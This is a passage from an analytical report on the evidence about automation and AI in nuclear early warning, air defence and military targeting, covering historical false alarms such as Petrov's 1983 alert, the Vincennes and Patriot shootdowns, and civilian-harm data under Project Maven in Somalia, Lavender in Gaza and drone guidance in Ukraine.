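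*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain, with preregistered hypotheses. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks its forces there with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version people control the launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect such an attack. The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

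| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia seems likelier to carry it out | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less support for defying it | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, slightly |
| Accidental nuclear use seems likelier | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear difference |

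In the 2023 experiment, participants read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the later experiments, which made the two versions more alike. The MPs' answers are puzzling because the MPs were less willing to defy the automated threat but did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain how a machine would behave, or thought it would be easier to justify backing down. With three outcomes and three samples, one or two of the differences could also be due to chance.

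If the effect is real, a state could gain from automation even with poor warning software. Fear of an accident might even strengthen the threat, since the other side would have more reason to back down. But a classifier that mistook a civilian airliner for a strike aircraft could then start a nuclear war. Explicit nuclear threats of either kind also had a disadvantage for Russia, because the British public then saw Russia as more dangerous and was more willing to increase military spending.

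The scenario made the threat unusually easy to believe because participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis, a leader could secretly keep a way to switch it off, and the other side would suspect that they had. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could not have used the system to make its threats more believable.

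## Warning and air-defence errors before machine learning

Warning and air-defence crews, unlike people in experiments, know that a wrong answer could kill someone. Some of their errors since the 1950s are well documented. These cases show where errors get into a system and what stops them, but not how often a trained model would fail, because the software of the time followed fixed rules.

The American record is much fuller than the Soviet one. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found almost no documents on Soviet accidents and had to rely on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

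### The moon, a dead rocket and sunlight

On 5 October 1960 a new American warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the moon as it rose over Norway. A radar calculates distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. The software matched the echo to a recent pulse, so it calculated that the moon was a few thousand kilometres away, a plausible distance for missiles.

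According to later accounts, mostly by journalists, the display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed its highest threat level, which meant an attack was nearly certain, and NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was in New York for a United Nations meeting, which made an attack that day very unlikely. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, includes an official history that mentions "echoes from the moon". The Archive adds that people quickly recognised the error but does not give a duration.

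Harmless objects continued to cause false alarms. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in a training exercise. The "threat fan" for one of them, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) told the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers ended the alert after five minutes, once tracking showed that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

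The best-known case began on the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system Oko reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more. The alarm went up the chain of command automatically. At the satellites' command centre, the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found no fault. They also could not see any missiles in the picture from the satellite's sensors. Petrov reported a false alarm. He later said he had done so after about five minutes.

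According to Podvig, Petrov thought that a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, and that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only a few missiles. He also knew that Oko, in service for only nine months, gave false alarms. The picture came from the same satellites, so it was not an independent check. Ground radars could have provided one, but only after any missiles had risen above their horizon. Petrov therefore relied mainly on his judgement of the Americans and his distrust of the system. An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The usual explanation is that sunlight was reflecting off high clouds.

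*False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, by Forden, describes four false alarms, two on each side, in which the superpowers "geared up for nuclear annihilation". Podvig thinks the 1983 alarm was less dangerous than that. Under Soviet procedure, an alarm could lead at most to a "preliminary command", which opened the links that would carry a launch order. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Alarms reached it fairly regularly, and Podvig knows of no evidence that it considered acting on this one. His argument is strong on procedure but weaker on what frightened leaders might have done, because the system was technically able to launch on warning alone.

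### Practice data and a faulty chip

Three times in less than two years, a Soviet or American warning system treated its own side's training or calibration data as real. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the main computer in training mode to show a visiting Communist Party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and the training data showed a missile attack from China. The alarm reached the General Staff. A higher command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 Soviet equipment mistook a calibration file containing the path of an American missile for a real missile track.

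On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles. Staff had been testing software on NORAD's warning computers, and a simulated attack somehow passed into the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the declassified documents leave the cause less certain. Four months later, NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, the computer or both had caused the failure, and engineers never managed to reproduce it.

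NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without the President. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). The alert ended after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed the attack. (According to the National Security Archive, NORAD reached its verdict at eight minutes.) *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, also from the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that NORAD had also contacted its radar sites, which had detected no attack.

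NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had suspected a false alarm almost from the start. Before the incident, they had asked for a separate computer for testing, but the Air Force had not found the money. Afterwards it spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors.

The alarm also worried the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, who wrote to President Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, who advised the State Department on Soviet affairs, privately thought Brezhnev had a point. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

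A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. At about 2.26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any missiles, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The SAC screen cleared, then showed missiles launched from Soviet territory. A Pentagon screen then showed submarine-launched missiles.

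No sensor had detected anything. To test its lines, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the missile counts would go. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's staff could not see the outgoing messages.

Officers at all the command posts disbelieved the numbers within minutes. SAC and the Pentagon also received data directly from the satellites and some of the radars, and that data showed no missiles. Hart and Goldwater mention two other clues: the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the displays at different command posts showed different attacks.

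The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of telephone conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference triggered precautions of its own, and an airborne command post in the Pacific prepared to leave and took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. Sagan found similar side effects in other nuclear safeguards.

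On 6 June NORAD ran the equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and caused another false alarm. Some bomber crews started their engines again. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo written that day, says officers handled the alarm without calling a threat assessment conference. GAO lists it as such a conference, probably by mistake. In July Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that engineers could not make the suspect chip fail again, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning, and gave its staff a display that showed what they were sending.

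A famous story about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, probably belongs to the June 1980 alarm. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote that Brzezinski received a call at 3 a.m. about 250 Soviet missiles, then a second call about 2,200. A minute before he meant to telephone Carter, Brzezinski learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected nothing. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to November 1979, and Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began shortly before 3 a.m. in Washington and a chip that put twos among zeros could produce the figure 2,200. Gates blamed an exercise tape, which points to November, so he or Brzezinski may have confused the two alarms.

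Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to starting a nuclear war. In 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be right, because starting a bomber's engines is a much earlier step than ordering it to attack.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from Andøya, in northern Norway. It flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, and a Russian warning radar on the Kola peninsula correctly detected it. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any Norway had launched from that site before.

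President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", a terminal for consulting military leaders, during the alarm. Podvig doubts this. No disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals, and some evidence suggests that, the day after the alarm, officials showed Yeltsin how his worked. Nobody has established how long the alarm lasted. In the usual account, radar crews tracked the rocket for several minutes until they could tell that it was not flying towards Russia.

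The physicist Theodore Postol is more worried by the case. In a statement from the Institute for Public Accuracy, he argues that Russia relied entirely on ground radars and so could mistake a harmless launch for an attack. He thinks the same error in a tense period would carry a very serious risk of nuclear war. Russian procedure gives his concern some support. According to an account cited by Barrett and colleagues, radar data alone can produce a "missile attack" signal, although the system may then apply stricter criteria and track the objects for longer.

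The dispute about Yeltsin also affects their estimate for calm times, because 1995 is their only case from such a period. Without it, their average estimate of the chance of a launch after a top-level false warning would rise from a third to a half, though such warnings would also look rarer.

### What the figure of 1,152 counts

Writers on accidental war often state that the American warning system produced 1,152 "moderately serious" false alarms. The number is the sum of eight yearly NORAD totals that researchers reprinted in the 1980s. It counts how many times officers called a missile display conference, the lowest level of telephone conference, to evaluate a possible threat to North America. NORAD counted routine conferences separately.

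| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on a possible threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 |
| 1984 | 2,988 | 153 |
| Total | 20,784 | 1,152 |

Hart and Goldwater gave the Senate the same figures for 1979, and their figures for the first half of 1980 (2,159 and 69) are consistent with the table. The total, an average of nearly three conferences a week, therefore looks genuine.

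"False alarm" is a misleading name for many of these events. Some involved real Soviet test launches that the sensors had detected correctly. Some writers have even described the routine conferences as false signs of attack, although officers held some of those conferences only because they had moved or adjusted a sensor.

Marsh, a US Navy lieutenant, used a much narrower definition. She counted a false alarm only when the system displayed nonexistent missiles and predicted they would land in territory the United States defends. By her count there were six from 1978 to 1980 and none afterwards. From 1981 to 1984, NORAD held 812 conferences on possible threats, so the count for those years could be 812 or zero, depending on the definition. Zero is probably too low, since GAO's 1985 testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, reports that false events had not stopped.

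The sixfold rise between 1977 and 1983 is weak evidence that the system was getting worse. Marsh points out that the United States had brought in more sensitive sensors, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed the criteria for calling a conference.

The table is also a poor guide to faults like the one in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater explain that computers and communications equipment sometimes sent false data when no sensor had detected anything. NORAD kept no records of these incidents before that June, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year.

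### RYAN

In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The operation's name, RYAN, came from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". Officers in London had to watch for signs such as lights on late in government buildings and unusual blood drives. Much of the public evidence comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. He said his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them. Moscow then took the reports as confirmation of its fears.

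Ministry lights stay on late for many reasons. If a sign is as common in peacetime as before an attack, its likelihood ratio is one, and even a hundred such signs provide no evidence of an attack. If an analyst wrongly gives each sign a ratio of 1.1 and treats the signs as independent, fifty of them will multiply the analyst's estimated odds of an attack by about 117. Nothing suggests that the KGB did this exact calculation, but anyone who adds up many weak signs can make the same mistake without noticing.

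The KGB's computer model, VRYAN, used about 40,000 weighted items to express Soviet power as a percentage of American power, according to a formerly secret 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The board wrote that the model's users considered 60 percent safe and 40 percent critical, and that the score had fallen to 45 percent by 1984. The report is the fullest public account of the model, and the National Security Archive obtained it after a 12-year fight, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The board relied on intelligence sources whose names remain secret, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

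There had been no attacks to compare the scores with, so no one could test whether a score of 45 meant greater danger than a score of 60, and the weights remained a matter of opinion.

How much RYAN frightened Soviet leaders is disputed. American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that the leaders saw no real danger of imminent war, but the board concluded in 1990 that relations may have been "on a hair trigger". RYAN is not known to have reported that an attack had begun. It more likely made a surprise attack seem more plausible, whereas Petrov dismissed his alarm partly because he found such an attack hard to believe.

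### The Vincennes and the Patriots

Air-defence crews have less time than nuclear warning crews, and some have fired on false warnings. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

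The ship's Aegis system, which combines radar data and directs its missiles, had tracked the airliner correctly. A Navy investigation under Rear Admiral William Fogarty examined the system's recordings, which showed the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one had reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

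The cruiser probably picked up the military code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner had moved on. The altitude error is harder to explain. The main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive readings. Some later analysts suspect the system had given the airliner a new track number and assigned its old one to a distant American aircraft that was descending. The investigators put more weight on stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which the crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft harmless, but he did not challenge the cruiser in time.

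On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The British inquiry found that the system's software had wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that category were broad and did not reflect the weapons Iraq had. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, received no working identification signal from the Tornado, and lacked the communications to check with their headquarters.

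On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system had reported a ballistic missile. One suspected cause is interference between nearby Patriot radars, which could create false tracks. Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready without intending to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired.

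In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. A system that mistook one in a thousand of those flights for a missile would have raised about 41 false alarms, compared with nine real attacks. The board also found that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

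Patriot batteries already shared software in 2003, and the loss of the F/A-18 ten days after the Tornado showed that the danger was not confined to one battery. Small Wars Journal therefore overstates the contrast between the Tornado's loss, which it attributes to the failure of one battery's identification system, and a flaw in a modern AI model, which it argues would spread to every unit that used it.

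### Would machine learning have helped?

Sorting the cases by what failed gives a mixed answer.

| What failed | Cases | Likely effect of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Software misread a harmless object or signal | Thule, Mount Hebo, the Kuril launch, the 1983 satellites, the Patriots | Could have helped, given similar examples in training |
| Practice data entered the live system | January 1978, March and November 1979 | Little effect, or worse |
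| Equipment corrupted a message | June 1980 | None |
| Operators lacked a launch notice | Norway 1995 | Little |
| Reports were biased | RYAN | Probably worse |
| People misread correct data | Vincennes | Could have helped |

Machine learning is most promising for errors like those of the Soviet satellites, because sunlight and cloud combine in more ways than engineers can write rules for. But a model would have had few or no relevant examples to learn from in either case, because the Thule radar was only just entering service when it detected the moon, and Oko was in its first September of operation. At Thule, a rule was enough once engineers knew about the problem, because the moon's position is predictable.

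A machine-learning model for the Patriot system could have learned from thousands of friendly flights but from far fewer examples of enemy anti-radiation missiles. Someone would still have had to set the threshold for firing in self-defence.

Practice data that leaks into a live warning system could be more dangerous with machine learning than without it. If a nuclear warning model was trained on simulated attacks, a similar simulation might match its training data better than a real attack would, and the model could report an attack with very high confidence. Keeping test computers separate from the live system prevents such leaks, whether or not the system uses AI.

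The June 1980 fault arose at a later stage than the analysis of sensor data, so a better classifier would have made no difference, and ordinary error checks were enough to fix it. In the Norwegian case, a classifier could have correctly reported a large, unfamiliar rocket without identifying its purpose. A language model that matched launch notices to radar tracks might have been more useful, but only if someone had entered the notice into the Russian system.

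A modern model would not have corrected the bias in RYAN's reports, and its precise score would have made them look more objective. On the Vincennes, a program might have labelled the aircraft a climbing airliner, but the crew had already discounted a civilian code and could have discounted the label too. An arrow showing whether the aircraft was climbing or descending might have helped as much.

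In November 1979 and June 1980, officers could also compare the processed warning with data that reached them by another route, and this check ended both alarms. An AI system that replaced the separate displays with one combined assessment would remove that check.

### Why the record looks reassuring

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch. Officers stopped every recorded alarm, but this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since a launch might have left no historians to study it. It is still some evidence, because if the system had often come close to disaster, some alarms should have reached the last step before a launch decision and stopped there. No American alarm is known to have reached the conference that includes the President, and Podvig knows of no account in which Soviet or Russian leaders issued the preliminary command because of a false alarm.

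Governments have kept other cases secret. The public learned only in 2012 of a minor false alert at NORAD on 28 May 1980, a week before the faulty chip caused the alert that sent bomber crews to their aircraft. Britain, France, China, India and Pakistan have published almost nothing about their own alarms.

The record also doesn't show whether officers could recognise a real attack, since someone who dismissed every alarm would have done as well as Petrov. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. That was fortunate, but the centres might also have disbelieved a genuine order. Hart and Goldwater similarly questioned whether American controllers could have handled a real attack that followed a burst of false data.

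Fatal air-defence errors do appear in the record, because they leave people alive to investigate them. Crews on the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries had one to a few minutes to decide, and they fired. The American nuclear crews had a little longer and a second source of data, which suggests that good judgement was not the only reason they avoided disaster. But investigators study aircraft that crews shot down far more often than aircraft that crews correctly left alone. The air-defence record therefore probably understates how well people catch a machine's mistakes, while the nuclear record probably overstates it.

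## Strike records from wars in which AI helped choose targets

Investigators usually study air-defence accidents one at a time, because there are so few. Armed forces that use recognition software in a war carry out hundreds or thousands of strikes, in principle enough to compare civilian harm before and after they adopted the software. But harm can also rise because a force strikes more often, or because its commanders loosen the rules on whom it may attack and how many bystanders it may kill.

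### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's image recognition reached the American special forces base at Baledogle, Somalia, in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study for the monitoring group Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's summary of the study, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), gives the figures. Recorded strikes rose from 64 to 153, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. The share of strikes in which civilians were reported killed or injured rose from about one in seven to more than one in five.

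Deaths per strike therefore rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. At the old rate, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for about 19.

The higher rate of harmful strikes could be due to chance. About nine of the 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the true rate had not changed, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes is far too large to be due to chance, but it has an obvious explanation other than Maven.

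In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared southern Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) reports that American forces had previously needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. After the declaration, they reportedly needed only reasonable certainty that a person belonged to an armed group, and they could accept civilian deaths that the laws of war allow. Commanders also no longer needed high-level vetting for each strike. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) quotes Donald Bolduc, who led American special operations forces in Africa until June 2017, as saying that the burden of proof "changed dramatically".

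The table combines The Intercept's yearly totals with the military's count for the last nine months of 2017, which Amnesty reports.

| Period | US strikes | Strikes per month | Rules | Maven in Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 14 | 1.2 | Strict | No |
| April to December 2017 | At least 34 | 3.8 | Looser | From December |
| 2018 | 47 | 3.9 | Looser | Yes |
| 2019 | 63 | 5.3 | Looser | Yes |

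The monthly strike rate tripled around the time the rules changed and barely moved in Maven's first year. The think tank New America counted 38 strikes in 2017, according to Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump’s Secret War in Somalia* (2019), which leaves about four for the three months before the change. Maven may have contributed to the further rise in 2019, though a decision to hit the armed group al-Shabaab harder would have had the same effect.

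Yemen is a rough check on this reading. Trump also loosened the rules for parts of Yemen in early 2017, and American strikes there rose from about 40 in 2016 to more than 120 in 2017. Policy changes can evidently triple a strike rate without new software.

The looser rules may also explain the higher death rate per strike. Amnesty investigated five incidents that killed 14 civilians in one Somali region. Ten died in three incidents between October and 6 December 2017, by which time Maven had been in the country for a few days at most. AFRICOM, the US command for Africa, rejected the allegations. Five cases that Amnesty chose can't establish a rate, but they suggest that civilian deaths were already rising before Maven could have caused them.

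Airwars' "before" period includes about eight months under the looser rules. A fairer test would compare those months with the two years after Maven arrived, since the rules were similar in both. But those eight months had so few strikes that only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

Even that test would treat every strike after December 2017 as a Maven strike, and the Pentagon keeps secret how many Maven aided. According to Bot Mutiny, Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed and that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible". The Intercept's version of the study is headlined *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), which is accurate but easy to read as a claim that AI caused the rise.

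The early models may have had little influence in either direction. According to Katrina Manson's book on the project, their detection accuracy was below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10. They probably did better in Somalia, because engineers had first trained them on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage. But analysts who saw a model miss most of what was on the screen would have had good reason to ignore it.

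### Who counts as a civilian

By February 2020, AFRICOM had admitted killing two civilians in Somalia since 2007, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* later raised the estimate to between 91 and 167, and lists five deaths admitted by the US. The Maven study has a higher minimum, 104, even though it covers only four of the nearly nineteen years in the Airwars tally. Presumably the study includes claims with weaker support, or Airwars has revised its records.

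The number of strikes is uncertain as well. The Intercept's totals for 2018 and 2019 add up to 110, about 40 fewer than Airwars recorded over almost the same two years. Some of the extra strikes may be American ones that the military never announced, and some may be the work of other countries such as Kenya, whose aircraft also bomb al-Shabaab. According to an analysis on the Somali news site Hiiraan Online, Airwars' broad criteria help to expose covert American strikes but could lead to other countries' attacks being blamed on the United States.

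Records of civilian casualty reports from the same months can conflict. New America's *The U.S. Counterterrorism Air War in Somalia Hits All-Time Strike Peak* (2019) found no reports of civilian casualties in the first 50 strikes of that year. Internal AFRICOM documents obtained by The Intercept listed seven reports from the first half of the year, alleging that American and allied attacks had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

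Changing the targeting rules can also change which of the dead are counted as civilians. Bolduc told Amnesty that forces could now treat men of military age as lawful targets if they were with known al-Shabaab members in areas judged sympathetic to the group. AFRICOM replied that this did not reflect its standards. If Bolduc is right, the looser rules led to more deaths and also caused some people who would previously have been counted as civilians to be counted as militants.

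The military is badly placed to correct such errors. AFRICOM had interviewed no civilian witnesses for any of the 37 reports of harm in Somalia and Libya that outside researchers reviewed. An internal Pentagon review in 2018 found that personnel are "generally unaware of misidentifications when they occur". Official records could therefore show almost no mistaken targets whether or not Maven was misidentifying them.

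### Gaza and the 10 per cent

The Gaza war is unusual because officers have described an error rate for software that marked people as targets. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They described one system, the Gospel, that marked buildings the army said militants used, and another, Lavender, that marked people suspected of belonging to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

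According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants from surveillance data and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Anyone who scored above a chosen threshold became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people, most of them thought to be junior militants.

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's choices by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. The officers said the army then approved the lists for general use. One of them described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

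A 10 per cent error rate on 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. The sample was big enough to measure the rate reasonably well, since 300 names would give a margin of error of about three or four percentage points either way. The larger problem is that the result applied only to the threshold in use at the time. An officer told Abraham that on days when targets ran out, the army attacked at a lower threshold, and that Lavender then began to mark police and civil defence workers. If, for example, 27,000 names met the original standard and lowering it added 10,000 more, error rates of 10 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second would mean 5,700 mistakes.

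The sample also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a broader category than fighting for it. A source who had worked with the data scientists said the training data included employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used the same broad definition, they would have counted such employees as correct identifications.

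Checking the target's sex would catch about half the mistakes if men and women were mistakenly targeted equally often. But it could not catch what the officer who described the check called the most common mistake, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain the short reviews, since 100 analysts working ten-hour days could have spent an hour on each of the 37,000 names in 37 days. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) argues that lists like Lavender's could be a useful starting point if there were enough analysts to investigate each recommendation. According to the officers, the army decided that investigating a junior militant was not worth the effort.

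The Israeli military calls it "completely false" that these systems choose targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike unlawfully. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Much of this is compatible with Abraham's account, since the military could require an independent examination and officers under pressure could still spend only 20 seconds on it.

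The military told the Guardian that it does not use AI to predict who is a militant. This denial is harder to accept because, in footage of a 2023 lecture obtained by Abraham, the head of an Israeli military data science centre described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. That is prediction in the ordinary sense, although he added that people make the final decisions. The lecture supports the officers' account of how the software worked, but not of how carefully anyone checked it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that the evidence points to speed more than accuracy, but that nobody can fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

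### When the right target is at home

Most of the civilian deaths the officers described could have happened even if Lavender had identified every target correctly. They said the army preferred to bomb junior militants at home, usually at night, and used tracking software called "Where's Daddy?" to learn when a target had arrived. Two said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target, and three said it used unguided bombs on such targets to save expensive bombs.

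In a hypothetical campaign, an air force bombs 100 homes, killing the targeted man and four relatives in each. Ten of the targeted men are not militants. The 90 correct strikes kill 360 civilians, and the ten mistaken ones kill 50. Perfect identification would have prevented only those 50 deaths, while a rule against bombing family homes would have prevented all 410.

Later reporting supports the claim that the rules changed first. The New York Times found in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The army reportedly approved Lavender's lists two weeks later. Abraham's sources also say the army needed automation because it had decided to target every member of Hamas's armed wing.

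Lavender could still have made the harm much greater. An army that allowed 20 civilian deaths per strike but had to investigate each junior militant by hand might have found only a few hundred men to bomb. If so, the permissive rules and the software each multiplied the other's effect, and it makes little sense to assign each a percentage of the deaths.

Casualty totals can't show whether AI targeting raised the death toll in Gaza. Gaza's Health Ministry counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks, when Abraham's sources say the army relied on Lavender most. In early 2026 a senior Israeli officer gave reporters the ministry's own figure of 70,000 killed, in a briefing that Israel Hayom (2026) called a public diplomacy mishap. By these counts, deaths per week were several times higher in the first six weeks than in the rest of the war, but those weeks also had the heaviest bombing and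 some of the loosest rules. Almost four-fifths of the recorded deaths came later, in ground fighting as well as air strikes.

The civilian share of the dead is also disputed. In August 2025, Abraham and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead that May, when the ministry's count of all deaths was about 53,000. If the list included every fighter killed, civilians would make up 83 per cent of the dead. Israel says it has killed about 20,000 fighters, which would put the civilian share nearer 62 per cent. Either share could result from careful identification with a high tolerance for civilian deaths, or from poor identification with a lower tolerance.

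### Hit rates in Ukraine

The software that keeps Ukrainian drones on target despite jamming takes over late in the flight. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, typically when the drone is a few hundred metres away from it, and the software follows that patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Max Makarchuk of Brave1 similarly forecast 80 per cent. The agreement may mean little, because both figures come from a small circle of Ukrainian officials and developers who want the technology to succeed.

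Hit rates without guidance software are better documented. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI reported in early 2025 that between 60 and 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Jakub Jajcay, who served in a volunteer drone team, found from his own records that 43 per cent of flights hit. When he included the missions his team had to refuse because of weather, jamming or faults, the figure fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. A developer could therefore double the apparent benefit of guidance software by comparing the hit rate per flight with the software to an older hit rate per mission requested without it.

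Suppose hit rates do double, and pilots misidentify 5 per cent of their targets. At a 40 per cent hit rate, 200 drones would hit 76 correct targets and four wrong ones, and 120 would miss or crash. At 80 per cent, 100 drones would also hit 76 correct targets and four wrong ones, but only 20 would miss or crash. Guidance software could therefore considerably reduce the danger from stray drones without preventing any mistaken attacks.

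The software can also cause errors if it loses the marked vehicle behind smoke or trees and locks on to another. Nobody appears to have published how often this happens. Russia publishes less information than Ukraine, which rewards its units with points for hits they can prove on video. The points system produces good evidence of successes but gives crews no reason to submit footage of mistaken strikes, such as a hit on an ambulance.

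Civilian deaths are better documented, but the records don't show what software was used. United Nations monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, most of them in territory under Ukrainian control. The monitors noted that a drone's camera should help its operator tell civilians from soldiers. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian operators around Kherson had attacked civilians deliberately. More accurate target recognition would not have saved those people, and better guidance would have made the attacks more likely to succeed.

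### Iran and the pace of strikes

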